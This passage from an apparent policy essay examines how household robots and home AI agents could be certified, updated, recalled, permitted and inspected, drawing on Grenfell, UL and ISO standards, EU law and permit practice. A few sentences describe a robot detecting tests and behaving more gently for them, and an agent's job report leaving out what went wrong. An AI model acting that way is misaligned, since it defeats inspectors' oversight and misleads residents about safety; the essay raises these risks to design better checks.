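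The same rule could make a robot maker's warnings enforceable, such as 1X's instruction to stay attentive while NEO is working. In practice, it would seldom apply to robots, because no federal law requires household robots to be listed, and no inspector visits when one arrives in a box and charges from an ordinary outlet. The code also accepts a web address in place of printed instructions, so a maker could rewrite its warnings after the sale. After an accident, it might be hard to establish which version the owner had seen.

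### When somebody changes a listed product

OSHA treats a change to a product's features or design as voiding its approval, even if the change was unintentional. For example, an electrician might cut a new opening in a listed panel, or an owner might put different parts inside a listed light fixture. After such a change, an employer must replace the product or have a laboratory approve it again.

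UL is more cautious. It treats the mark as the maker's declaration that the product complied when it left the factory. After a modification, UL says, only an on-site evaluation can show whether the product still complies, and a contractor can't replace that evaluation with a new label. The local inspector decides whether the change is large enough to need an evaluation.

Both positions work when changes are rare and visible, but an update can change what a robot does without changing how it looks. Read literally, OSHA's position would end the approval at the first update that altered the robot's features. Under UL's position, the laboratory would no longer know whether the robot complied.

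Ordinary appliances have had this problem for years. In January 2014, GE released an update that let owners preheat their existing wall ovens from outside the home (GE, 2014). The heating elements had not changed, but an oven could now heat up in an empty house.

### The Grenfell Tower tests

Listing also depends on honest testing. On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, an apartment block in west London, spread to the building's new cladding and killed 72 people. The fire spread so fast mainly because the cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In its final report of September 2024, a public inquiry blamed the use of such materials partly on "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation.

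Arconic sold its panels in two forms: flat sheets riveted in place, and sheets folded into shallow boxes called cassettes. In French tests that began in 2004, the cassettes performed much worse in fire. A 2008 British certificate nevertheless covered both forms based on results for the riveted one, and the builders at Grenfell used cassettes. The inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed how dangerous the cassettes were.

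Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, failed its first large-scale wall test in 2014. It passed the second after putting fire-resistant boards at critical points in the wall, but left the boards out of its marketing. The inquiry found that the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, was complicit. A third company, Kingspan, supplied only a small part of the insulation. It changed its product in 2006 but kept selling it for tall buildings on the basis of a 2005 test of the older version.

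Arconic denies misleading anyone. Kingspan has acknowledged failings but says that they did not cause the fire.

Unannounced factory visits might have caught Kingspan's change, because the product no longer matched the one tested. They would have done little in the other two cases, where the factory could make exactly what it had promised and the problem was what the test had covered. A robot maker could likewise test a humanoid with padded hands and sell it with hard ones, or have a remote operator quietly help it through the difficult part of a test. When a product updates itself, its maker can end up relying on an old test result for a new version without being dishonest.

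Software also lets a manufacturer cheat by making a product behave differently during a test, which is impossible with insulation. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained software that could recognize an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. A robot could similarly be programmed to move more gently whenever its cameras showed a laboratory.

The inquiry recommended that manufacturers hand over a product's full testing history and that certificates include all the supporting results. For a robot, that history should include failed attempts, the software version used in each, and any help from an operator. Laboratories could also test robots borrowed from customers' homes, which the manufacturer has less opportunity to prepare.

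### Standards for household robots

A laboratory needs a standard to test against, and the closest fit for a household humanoid is ISO 13482. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2014 as *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*. It covers three types of machine, including a "mobile servant robot", a fair description of NEO. It deals with physical contact between robots and people but excludes toys, medical devices and industrial robots. ISO warned at publication that no exhaustive, internationally recognized data existed on pain or injury from collisions, so engineers had no complete set of agreed limits for how hard a robot may bump into a child.

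In mid-June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the 2014 edition as current. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was an unpublished final draft awaiting formal approval. There seems to have been no announcement of its publication since. Ingold gives 2025 as the year of the update, probably because ISO registered the draft on July 24, 2025.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision leaves out the hardest part, which is how a robot and the people around it keep changing each other's behavior. For example, an elderly man may step back when the robot approaches, and the robot may then move into the space he needs to keep his balance. The draft acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable behavior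 and wrong decisions by the robot, but it has no binding limits, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise from this interaction.

That criticism is narrower than saying the standard sets no limits, since Lee also refers to its impact limits. The lack of enforcement is normal, because standards bodies write documents and leave enforcement to governments and customers. The missing test methods are a more serious fault. Officials in New Zealand had a rule about damp walls but no test for it, and they ended up checking other things. Lee also asks whose way of walking should count as normal in any test for the standard, and says that older people, often the intended users, have no systematic place in the groups drafting it. A committee could partly address this by including people with walking frames among its test subjects.

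The main American standard is UL 3300, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024). It covers the safety of a robot's movements and other robotic functions, but excludes robots intended to move people or steady them on their feet, including in the home. It could therefore cover a robot that fetches a glass of water, but not one that helps someone out of bed. For commercial service robots, the scope refers to machines that can keep working without a trained person intervening, which may exclude Tau's cleaning robots because their operators take over when necessary.

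Certification under UL 3300 has barely begun. According to *Consumer and Commercial Robots*, UL Solutions offers certification to both UL 3300 and ISO 13482 and can assess humanoids. But the first robot for public places that it certified, in March 2026, was Simbe's Tally, which travels along supermarket aisles scanning the shelves (UL Solutions, 2026). OSHA added UL 3300 to its list of recognized test standards on December 31, 2025, almost 18 months after UL applied (Federal Register, 2025). That recognition applies only to workplace products that need certification.

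Neither standard was designed around the danger of a humanoid falling over. Prather and Keller point out that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stand steadily by themselves. ISO is preparing a standard for robots that need power to keep their balance, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), but it applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. For household robots, it refers readers back to standards such as ISO 13482.

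Someone will have to adapt the balance requirements for homes. Prather and Keller suggest that three standards bodies divide the work on humanoids, with ASTM developing test methods, IEEE performance measures, and ISO safety thresholds. The division is sensible, but until the three bodies finish, a laboratory could certify a humanoid's battery, motors and charger more confidently than it could certify that the robot can fall without hurting anyone.

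### Starting an oven from outside the home

Oven standards already restrict software agents, although their drafters had people with phones in mind. UL 858, the American safety standard for household electric ranges, has a supplement on connected models. One clause, quoted by the testing company Intertek, allows remote cooking on an induction cooktop that regulates its own heat, but the user must first enable remote operation at the appliance. After that, the user may use the remote functions repeatedly.

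Some makers are stricter. Sub-Zero's *E Series Oven Remote Ready Setup with App* tells owners to enable remote start before each use, and they have to start the broil and self-clean functions at the oven itself. On Samsung ranges, the user closes the door and presses a button to confirm the oven is ready. But at least one range on the market has a setting that allows remote operation at any time, and its manual warns owners not to store anything flammable inside.

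Whether an oven requires a button press each time or allows a permanent setting matters more when an agent gives the command. Someone starting the oven from the office may remember leaving a plastic tray in it, but an agent following a standing instruction may know only that the oven will accept the command. Requiring a button press each time means that somebody has recently stood in front of the oven, while with a permanent setting the last person to check it may have been the previous owner of the house.

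Household robots create a further problem. A humanoid could press the button itself, perhaps as one step in its instructions for making dinner, without anyone having looked inside the oven. The simplest fix is to supplement the first rule in the draft code with a ban on robots pressing remote-start buttons. Oven makers could instead require a resident's PIN, but changes to their standard, UL 858, are slow to take effect. According to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2025), revisions from April and June 2025 take effect on August 6, 2028.

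### Approving software that keeps changing

The strictest way to deal with updates is to test every version. Makers already submit changes in a product's construction to the laboratory, as UL Solutions' *Follow-Up Services* describes, and the same treatment suits software that changes rarely, such as the controls on a gas valve. For a humanoid robot it would be very slow. Suppose that a full test takes six weeks and the maker finishes a new version every two weeks. Three versions would always be in testing. A repair for a serious security flaw would reach customers six weeks late, and until then hackers could take over any robot running an approved version.

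Testing only the software that affects safety would reduce the delay. UL's *Standard for Safety for Remote Software Updates* (UL 5500, 2018) takes this approach, covering software that affects a product's safety or its compliance with the standard for that product. It also includes a check that an update suits the hardware, which should help prevent a repeat of the LockState case. It doesn't cover encryption methods or how the maker develops its software. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission's page *Internet of Things (IoT) / Connected Products* lists UL 5500 among its voluntary standards. For elevators, ISO's *Electrical requirements for lifts, escalators and moving walks* (2025) addresses both on-site and remote updates, but it doesn't apply to elevators installed before its publication.

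In a thermostat, it's fairly easy to separate the part that prevents overheating from the part that draws the screen. A humanoid robot could have a similar separation, with a small program that limits its speed and force whatever the larger AI model decides. The laboratory would test that program thoroughly and retest it whenever it changed. The AI model needs its own tests too, because a robot can stay within those limits and still put a bottle of drain cleaner where a two-year-old can reach it.

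#### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulators can approve some changes to a device in advance. Since a 2022 change in the law, the US Food and Drug Administration can authorize a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how they could affect safety. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without applying again. Any change outside the plan that needs the agency's approval requires a new application.

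A robot maker might get approval to improve its robot's towel folding with data from new homes, as long as every version passed the same tests of speed, force and safe stopping. The approval wouldn't cover adding ladder work or wiring. Utah takes a similar approach to AI prescriptions.

An update meant to change one skill in an AI model can also change others. Training a robot to fold towels faster could make it grip other objects harder, and a plan that required tests only of towel folding would miss this. The maker would need to repeat all the safety tests for each version, preferably in simulation first and then on actual robots. The laboratory would keep some of the tests secret so that the maker couldn't train for them.

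The Food and Drug Administration can insist on such plans because many medical devices can't go on sale without its permission. Household robots need no such permission, but a private laboratory could impose similar terms by contract. A maker that released a kind of change the laboratory hadn't approved would lose the right to use its certification mark. Losing the mark would matter only if shops, insurers or state law required it.

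#### Releasing an update in stages

Staged release tests an update in customers' homes. Suppose a maker sends an update to 1,000 of 100,000 homes and waits. If the update causes a failure in 1% of homes, the maker should expect about 10 failures in the first group. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the maker would almost certainly notice in time to spare the other 99,000 homes.

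Staged release is good at stopping common faults but poor at finding rare ones, even when they are serious. Suppose the fault instead affects only 1 home in 10,000. The chance of seeing no failures in the first group of 1,000 homes is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. The update would then probably go to everyone and cause about 10 failures in all. That might be acceptable if the failures are dropped plates, but not if they are fires.

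The calculation also assumes that failures soon become visible. Loose wiring may go unnoticed for longer, so a month of good reports from 1,000 homes would provide very little evidence about the quality of a robot's electrical work. Somebody has to test the connections directly. The first 1,000 homes also need to differ in age, layout and occupants, because ElMallah and colleagues' results varied so much from house to house.

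No single method is enough for a household robot. The most promising arrangement is probably to test the program that enforces the robot's physical limits separately, approve a change plan for everything else, and release updates in stages even when they fall within the plan. Software is easier to check against its certified version than circuit breakers are. A factory inspector can compare only a few breakers with the certified type, but a robot can report a digital fingerprint of its software every day. If the maker protects that report against tampering, a laboratory could check every robot in use. Matching fingerprints would show only that the robots run the approved version, which might itself be unsafe.

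### Recalls

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which has authority over most household products, can act if an unsafe version gets through, but it has no general power to approve products before sale. It can write a mandatory standard only where a voluntary one wouldn't reduce the risk enough or companies wouldn't follow it. Ingold notes that the commission's methods suit products that stay much the same after leaving the factory, and that it has not finalized a mandatory standard for household robots with AI. Without a federal standard, California could set its own.

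A company must tell the commission within 24 hours of obtaining information suggesting that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission can order a repair, replacement or refund after a hearing, or go to court over an imminent danger, but it negotiates nearly all recalls. In April 2021, the commission warned families with small children to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after one child died and others were pulled underneath. Peloton objected, then recalled about 125,000 treadmills in May. It later paid a $19 million penalty, partly for not reporting the hazard promptly.

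To limit the danger, Peloton also used software to add a passcode lock. A software repair can avoid the main weakness of ordinary recalls, which is that owners ignore them. In a 2017 review, the commission found that companies had corrected only about 6% of recalled products in consumers' hands. An automatic update can reach almost every connected product within days.

But a repair that arrives quickly can still be inadequate. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and the company sent the repair as a software update. Four months later, after further crashes involving updated cars, federal regulators began investigating whether the repair worked. Going back to the previous version may be no better, because it would reopen any security hole the update had closed.

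For robots, a recall order should therefore be able to switch off one function, such as cooking, and leave the rest running. Makers would have to build in that option before the sale. The commission's authority over software agents is also unclear. The law covers an "article" and its component parts, which clearly includes a robot or a connected oven. It much less clearly covers an agent that runs on a company's servers and sends commands to somebody else's oven.

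### Two European laws

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, adds rules for products that change after sale. According to *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, makers of robots with "self-evolving behaviour" will have to document foreseeable future behavior as well as current behavior. They will also have to account for contact with people and protect the machine against tampering, including through later updates. Osborne Clarke gives the start date as January 14, which was in the original text until the EU corrected it.

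An outside body must assess a machine if a self-evolving machine-learning system performs one of its safety functions. A maker can avoid this assessment by keeping safety functions in ordinary software, which would often be safer too. Osborne Clarke treats consumer robots as covered by the regulation. But the regulation exempts many electrical household appliances, and some makers will surely argue that the exemption includes household robots, such as one that washes dishes.

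The regulation also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a physical or digital change that creates or increases a risk in a way the maker did not foresee or plan. This resembles the American medical plans, except that the maker does not need advance approval. A maker that described a wide range of future updates in its documents could apparently release them without approval, so long as its original assessment covered the risks. However, machines must keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

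The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost all products that connect to a network, including software sold separately. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively using, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 11, 2027, they must also assess security risks before sale and provide security updates for the product's expected lifetime, usually at least five years. Osborne Clarke reports that fines can reach 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

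A less noticed provision of the act requires makers, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from updates that add or change functions. This is especially useful for home agents because an owner could accept a fix for a hacked camera without also accepting an update that lets a robot use the stove. A regulator could likewise allow the security fix immediately while it reviewed the new function. The act also puts smart locks and general-purpose home assistants in a category that needs an outside assessment unless the maker follows recognized European standards. It therefore applies directly to the agent in the empty house, which the robot standards don't cover.

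Both laws concern safety before and during use. Compensation for injuries comes under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026.

### Ingold's four tiers

Not every machine needs the same amount of checking. Ingold, who works in AI governance, proposes that the United States sort them by what they can physically do and how independently they do it:

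1. Stationary AI assistants, such as smart speakers and fixed cameras, are low risk, and existing rules for connected devices are largely enough.
2. Mobile robots that don't move limbs autonomously, such as vacuums and delivery robots, are a moderate risk.
3. Mobile robots that do move limbs autonomously, including home robots with arms and hands, are high risk, because their sensors are always on and they make physical decisions by themselves.
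4. Humanoid robots that care for children, elderly people or patients have the highest risk, because the people are vulnerable and some decisions affect whether they live.

Requirements would increase with the tier. Ingold wants machines assessed before sale, with change plans like the medical ones, and would make companies that ignore the safety framework easier to sue. Companies would also have to report injuries, near misses, privacy violations and unexpected behavior. An existing agency would take the lead, or Congress would create something like a "National Robotics Safety Board". Ingold concedes that some of the lines between tiers will look arbitrary, that assessments would cost American companies money, and that new federal rules are unlikely soon.

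The tiers work well for a robot vacuum or a humanoid in a nursing home. They work badly for software agents, because a smart speaker that can unlock the front door and start the oven would be in the lowest tier just because it can't move. Teleoperation causes a similar problem. A humanoid whose operator controls every arm movement has no autonomous limbs, so a literal reading puts it in the second tier with the vacuums, though it weighs as much as a person and can fall on somebody.

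Care settings are also hard to define in a private home. NEO would move from the third tier to the fourth if a grandmother with dementia came to stay, and its maker might never know. A maker could reasonably assume that some customers have small children or frail relatives, and design every household humanoid for them.

It would be better to attach the requirements to functions. Unlocking an outside door, heating food, gripping a person and touching house wiring could each have a test, whether the product is a speaker or a humanoid robot. If an update added one of these functions, the maker would have to leave it switched off until it passed the test.

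## Permits and inspections: registering a job and checking it

A certified circuit breaker can still start a fire if somebody connects it badly. Certification covers a type of product and a license covers a worker, so the trades regime needs another way to check the work in a particular house. A city learns about a job through a permit, and an inspector looks at the work before a wall covers it.

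### From application to sign-off

California requires a permit for most work on a house's structure, wiring, plumbing or gas lines. The exemptions cover work that is unlikely to hurt anyone, such as painting, laying carpet, hanging cabinets or plugging in an appliance. Replacing a water heater needs a permit, because a badly vented gas heater can fill a house with carbon monoxide. Cities differ on whether replacing a light fixture needs a permit, and many exempt it if the new fixture uses the existing wires. A city's rule also affects who may do the job, since California's license exemption for small jobs covers only work that needs no permit.

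For larger jobs, a plan reviewer compares the drawings with the code before work starts. A kitchen rewiring may get its permit the same day, while a permit for an addition can take weeks. Governments are under pressure to shorten that wait. In July 2026, Miami-Dade County (2026) announced an ordinance requiring a same-day program for certain residential projects. California requires most cities to use software that checks standard rooftop solar designs and issues permits automatically. A robot could fill in such an application itself, so paperwork need not prevent it from registering its work.

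The applicant pays a fee, which in California may not exceed the reasonable cost of the service. Rough-in and final inspections follow, as in the Oakland kitchen. The building department issues a correction notice if it finds a fault, and it can order dangerous work to stop. The final sign-off closes the permit but doesn't guarantee the work. California law generally protects a city from lawsuits over a careless inspection.

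### Work that no inspector sees

The permit system depends on people applying for permits, and for some kinds of work most don't. DNV GL, a consulting firm, estimated in its *HVAC Permit and Code Compliance Market Assessment* (2017) that 8 to 29% of replacement heating and cooling systems in California homes had permits. The range is wide partly because nobody records how many systems contractors replace. In *Not (Officially) in My Backyard* (2024), Jo, Vallebueno and colleagues used aerial images of San José to estimate that owners had built three or four small backyard homes without a permit for every one with a permit.

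Owners and contractors have strong reasons to evade permits for these jobs, and there seems to be no reliable figure for how often this happens across all home work. A permit costs money, takes time, may raise the property tax, and brings an official who could notice older violations. A contractor who offers to skip it can bid lower. The owner has little reason to object until a buyer's inspector asks about the permit years later.

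Robots could register jobs more reliably than people do. A maker could program a robot to register every electrical job before starting it. The robot would gain nothing by skipping this step, but its maker or owner might, so the state would have to make registration a condition of enabling the robot to do electrical work. Owners running their own copy of an open model could still avoid registering.

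Inspectors have little time for the jobs they do see. The Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule, which rates local building departments for insurers, uses a benchmark of ten inspections a day per inspector. In an eight-hour day, that allows 48 minutes for each inspection, including driving and paperwork. Fatigue also affects inspections. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) found that food-safety inspectors reported fewer violations as their working day went on. Building inspectors may not behave the same way, but they also judge one job after another by eye while keeping to a schedule.

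Staff are scarce as well. In a 2014 survey by the National Institute of Building Sciences, more than four in five code officials expected to leave the profession by 2029. Many departments already pay for outside help. A staff report reproduced by Coastside Buzz shows that San Mateo County's planning department relied on contractors to review plans when its director asked for a three-year contract for AI plan review. The contract was worth up to $1,211,000. Such software can check drawings, but a person still has to inspect the work on site.

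An official who can hold up a construction project can also take bribes to let it proceed. In 2015, Manhattan prosecutors charged 50 people, including city inspectors, in bribery cases involving New York buildings. In 2023, a federal judge sentenced Bernard Curran, a former senior building inspector in San Francisco, to a year and a day in prison. Curran had admitted taking illegal rewards, including donations that an engineer's clients made to a sports charity Curran supported. Prosecutions cover only the bribes that somebody discovered, so they are weak evidence of how common bribery is.

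### The right to turn an inspector away

An inspector can't simply walk into a home. In 1963, Roland Camara rented the ground floor of a San Francisco apartment building and apparently lived in part of it, which the building's occupancy permit didn't allow. He repeatedly refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant, and the city charged him with a crime. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the Constitution gave him the right to refuse.

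The court also made the warrants fairly easy to get. A city can rely on reasonable general standards, such as the age of the buildings in an area or the time since the last inspection, and doesn't need evidence that a particular home violates the code. It doesn't need a warrant in an emergency.

Most permit inspections don't need a warrant because owners who want the job signed off let the inspector in. Residents have no such reason to admit someone to check an agent that manages heating and locks. A city that wanted to inspect a random sample of homes with agents would need each resident's consent or a warrant. Under the reasoning in *Camara*, a judge could probably approve inspections of homes where robots had done electrical work, though courts don't seem to have considered this. Asking residents for permission would be simpler, but those who refuse may differ from those who agree. For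 example, someone who has disabled an agent's safety limits is unlikely to let an inspector in.

Officials could instead ask the company for its records, but *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) limits how they may do it. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because a hotel had no chance to have a neutral party review the demand before facing a penalty. A city could apparently require robot companies to keep action logs, but a company would need a similar chance to object before handing them over. That protects the company, but the family in the video may never learn of the request unless the law requires someone to tell them.

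### San Mateo County's robot permit

San Mateo County has come closest to adopting a permit for robots, though the permit would cover a business's use of robots rather than each job. Supervisor Ray Mueller proposed it in August 2026, mainly out of concern about battery fires and lost jobs. Lithium-ion batteries can keep reheating after a fire starts, and Mueller wanted permit fees to pay for the special equipment firefighters need.

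Cartwright (2026), in *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots*, lists the conditions in the proposal. An applicant would have to show that its robots met sanitation and disability-access standards, had emergency kill switches, and had no active recalls or pattern of catastrophic failure. A trained person would have to supervise them on site at all times. Most of these conditions make sense for a restaurant. The kill-switch requirement needs more careful wording, because cutting the power can make a humanoid fall.

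The supervisors approved Mueller's resolution unanimously on August 11. KQED explained that the resolution only directed county staff to draft an ordinance, although ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) described the conditions as new requirements. Mueller told KQED that the legislation wasn't meant to put guardrails on the technology, which is hard to reconcile with a kill switch and a full-time supervisor. He also wanted to know where businesses were using robots. "Data like that is like gold to public agencies," he said. Holly Elmore of Pause AI, which wants to pause frontier AI development, welcomed the county's effort but told ABC7 that officials would struggle to anticipate what could go wrong.

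On September 15, the supervisors voted 4–0 to advance the ordinance, which no longer depends on whether a robot looks human. According to *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (Thubron, 2026), it covers robots that run on rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, use cameras or sensors, and operate with some autonomy in spaces accessible to workers or the public. A business would have to disclose who made its robots, provide safety information, and submit an assessment of the economic impact and a plan for any workers the robots replace.

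That plan must commit the business to one of three options: move the workers to other jobs at equal or better pay, give them 60 days' notice and severance, or pay a "County Automation Impact Fee" into a retraining fund. Building permits have no such requirement; a city doesn't ask a contractor who buys a pipe-bending machine whether it replaced an apprentice. The workforce rules may be good policy, but they give a business a reason to avoid registering, and a permit system that depends on people applying already has trouble getting them to apply.

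The ordinance applies only to businesses in unincorporated areas, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). Most residents live in the county's 20 cities and towns, which would have to adopt their own rules. In mid-September the ordinance still needed a final vote and would take effect 30 days after it. No report of that vote seems to have appeared since.

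The ordinance probably would not cover a robot hired to clean a private home. The company sending the robot is a business, but a living room isn't open to the public. A home might count as a space accessible to workers if a nanny or a care aide works there, though Mueller's original proposal was about places such as restaurants and shops. A household that bought its own NEO would almost certainly be outside the ordinance, because it isn't a business. The county would therefore learn about robots in cafés before it learned about robots in homes, including those that carry small children.

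### Paying for inspections in Florida

Miami-Dade County, Florida, tried to regulate sidewalk delivery robots, but its own budget rules were an obstacle. In its draft ordinance, the county cited heavy foot traffic and found that unregulated robots could endanger pedestrians. The proposed rules included speed limits and restrictions on where the robots could operate or sit idle (Cabrera, 2026, *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*). The county's transportation committee passed the rules in October 2026, according to Miami Today's *Robot food cart rules require delivery slowdown* (2026).

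Then commissioners learned that regulating the robots would cost more than the fees would bring in, which the county code doesn't allow. They shelved the plan, as Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) reported at the start of December. In any county, a small fleet can't pay for specialist inspectors, but without them the county may not know what the fleet is doing.

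Miami Beach adopted rules in February 2026 that require operators of delivery robots to monitor them actively, make them more visible, carry insurance and keep proper documents, according to Miami Today's *Miami Beach puts delivery robots on shorter leash* (2026). Most of that work falls on the companies. Florida law prevents cities from banning the robots or capping their number, as the Miami Herald explains. If a state passed a similar law for household robots, cities would lose much of their power to regulate them through permits.

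San Francisco set fees of $860 to test one delivery robot on its streets and $1,995 to test three, with permits lasting 180 days, according to SFBay's *SF sets fees for sidewalk delivery robot testing*. Assuming an hour of an inspector's time costs a city $150, including overhead, $860 pays for less than six hours. Tau charges the same $150 for five hours of cleaning. An hour-long inspection of every visit would make the business unviable, but inspecting one visit in 1,000 would add only 15 cents to the cost of each.

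A city also has different authority over sidewalks than over private homes. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 291-19* (2019) created an Office of Emerging Technology and requires permits for new devices on public rights-of-way. A city can set conditions for using its streets because it manages them. Inside a private home, it must rely on its general power to protect health and safety, as building codes do.

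### Controls that change after the inspection

Software in buildings already goes uninspected, even where inspectors visit regularly. In Commercial Observer's *It’s Time to Treat New York’s AI Building Systems the Same as Fire Systems*, Mary Michaels, a graduate student who used to work in construction, points out that New York City doesn't require inspections of AI control software in private buildings. Such software can control doors, elevators, smoke fans and backup power. City officials check fire and building safety but don't audit how the software makes decisions once people have moved in.

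Michaels wants the city to treat these systems as regulated equipment. The Department of Buildings would review the plans and issue a permit, and independent reviewers would test the system before anyone moved in. The tests would include cutting the cloud connection and feeding the system false sensor readings. Reviewers would return every year or two to compare the software's behavior with its documented purpose, check its version history and sample its past decisions.

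The tests are well chosen because they create the conditions in which software is most likely to fail. The yearly schedule is less convincing, because an inspection could come eleven months after a change like the one in Michaels's example, an access rule sent out at 2 a.m. If the maker releases an update every two weeks, 26 versions will have run in the building between visits. An annual test also needs some continuous check, which is why Michaels asks for tamper-evident logs as well.

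The proposal concerns towers, where one failure can lock out hundreds of people and an owner can spread the cost of a review over many tenants. Neither is true of a single house, but a software agent that controls the locks in 100,000 houses could lock out even more people, and its maker could pay for one thorough review that covers every house.

### What an inspector of agents would look at

A rough-in inspection works because the evidence stays in place. An inspector can still pull on a cable a week after it was installed. Most of an agent's actions leave little evidence. If a robot carries a pan of hot oil past a child at noon, the kitchen looks the same at two o'clock as it would if the robot had waited for the child to move away. An inspector therefore needs to watch the action as it happens or have a record of it.

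#### Action logs

An action log is the cheapest record and the only one that can cover every job. For the ceiling light, the log could show whether the robot followed the draft code's sequence for making sure the wires were dead. A program could check that sequence for 100,000 jobs overnight, and check the last as thoroughly as the first.

The log has to be hard to alter. A common method is to attach a short code, called a hash, to each entry, computed from that entry and the code before it. Changing an old entry changes its code and every later one. If the robot sends the latest code to an independent body each day, the company can't change earlier entries without the body being able to detect it. This method can detect later changes to the entries, but not sensor errors in the original record.

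An agent's own written account of a job is weaker evidence than a log of its sensor readings and commands, because the account may leave out whatever went wrong. For example, a robot could report a light as installed without mentioning that one screw wouldn't tighten. An inspector should read the torque measurement from the wrist motor and use the robot's summary as a guide to where to look.

How much privacy a resident loses depends on what the log contains. Breaker positions and voltage readings reveal little. The times at which doors lock and heating turns down reveal when a house is empty, which would be useful to a burglar. Continuous video reveals almost everything else. A sensible log would hold readings and commands for every job, keep any video in the home under the resident's control, and release only the footage that concerns the regulated work.

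#### Test visits

An inspector can also stage a situation and watch what the agent does. For example, the inspector could put a robot electrician in a test house with planted hazards, such as a light fixture too heavy for its electrical box. Because the inspector knows which hazards are there, they can count how many the robot finds, which an ordinary inspection never shows. California's licensing board already uses a similar method in its stings against unlicensed contractors.

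A test house protects customers' privacy because no customer lives there, but it is artificial. A robot may do well in it because its maker has learned what to expect, or because its software detects that it is being tested. The inspector can reduce that risk by changing the hazards, borrowing ordinary houses and booking through the same app as everyone else.

#### Random samples of real jobs

Checking finished jobs at random avoids an artificial setting. England and Wales check much domestic electrical work by sampling. An electrician who belongs to an approved scheme can certify their own work, and the scheme notifies the local authority. An assessor visits regularly to examine a sample of the electrician's jobs, so most jobs never get an individual inspection.

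Random sampling suits robots even better than electricians, because a visit to one robot's job also gives information about every other robot running the same version, not mainly about the one that did the work. However, the inspector has to take down the fixture to see the connections and needs the resident's permission. A small payment would persuade more people to agree and make the sample more representative. Only the visited households lose some privacy, for half an hour each.

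#### Remote video

Many building departments now allow inspections by video call for simple jobs such as a replaced water heater. The contractor holds the phone, and the inspector asks to see the vent or the label. With a robot, the inspector could look through its cameras and ask it to tug on a wire.

Inspecting by video saves the drive, so one official could check several times as many jobs in a day. It also brings back the rough-in inspection. The robot could join the wires, wait while the inspector looks, and close the fixture only after approval. But the inspector sees only what the camera is pointing at, and a loose connection may look like a tight one. Video also lets an official see into a home through a machine that a company controls. A live view limited to the ceiling, with the resident present and no recording, would be much less intrusive than the stream that teleoperation companies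 already receive.

### How many clean jobs are enough?

Inspectors who find no faults in a sample of jobs can't conclude that the other jobs have none. Suppose each job has a probability *p* of leaving a serious fault, independently of the others. The chance that *n* jobs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a perfect record would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

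| Jobs checked, all clean | Failure rate below (95% confidence) | Inspector-days at ten jobs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3,000 |

The first two rows match the stages of Utah's pilot with AI prescriptions. They are reasonable for acne cream, but in wiring, a failure rate just under 0.6% could still mean almost 600 dangerous lights in 100,000 homes. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 jobs without a fault. If one of those jobs has a fault, the requirement rises to roughly 47,000 jobs.

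The calculation generously assumes that inspectors catch every fault and that jobs are independent. If inspectors miss half the faults, they need 60,000 clean inspections to support the same conclusion. If 30,000 jobs take place in only 1,000 houses and the robot's mistakes depend mostly on the house, the evidence may be little stronger than that from 1,000 independent jobs, which would rule out only fault rates above 0.3%.

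Updates are the hardest problem. The count applies to only one version of the software, and a maker that releases a new version every two weeks would need 300 full-time inspectors to finish 30,000 checks before the next release. Restarting the count for every update would be too strict, since some updates change only the robot's voice, but keeping the whole record would be too lenient for an update that affects its hands. A regulator could reasonably keep the old record if the electrical functions and the program limiting the robot's force were unchanged, the full set of safety tests gave the same results, and a new sample of a few hundred jobs passed inspection.

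Nobody has ever asked a human electrician to prove their reliability with 30,000 clean jobs, which would take 60 years at 500 jobs a year. Society accepts less evidence about people partly because one electrician's bad habit affects far fewer homes than a failure shared across a fleet. The higher standard for fleets is fair, and only a fleet could complete enough jobs to meet it.

### Who would do the inspecting?

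A county that can't afford to regulate delivery carts won't hire 300 people to inspect robots. Private firms could do some of the work, as they already do in construction. Florida lets an owner hire a private provider for plan reviews and inspections instead of using the local department. A 2025 California law lets applicants hire a private architect or engineer to check the plans for small residential buildings if the city takes more than about a month. Private inspectors are often faster and may know more, but they rely on repeat business from the builders they inspect.

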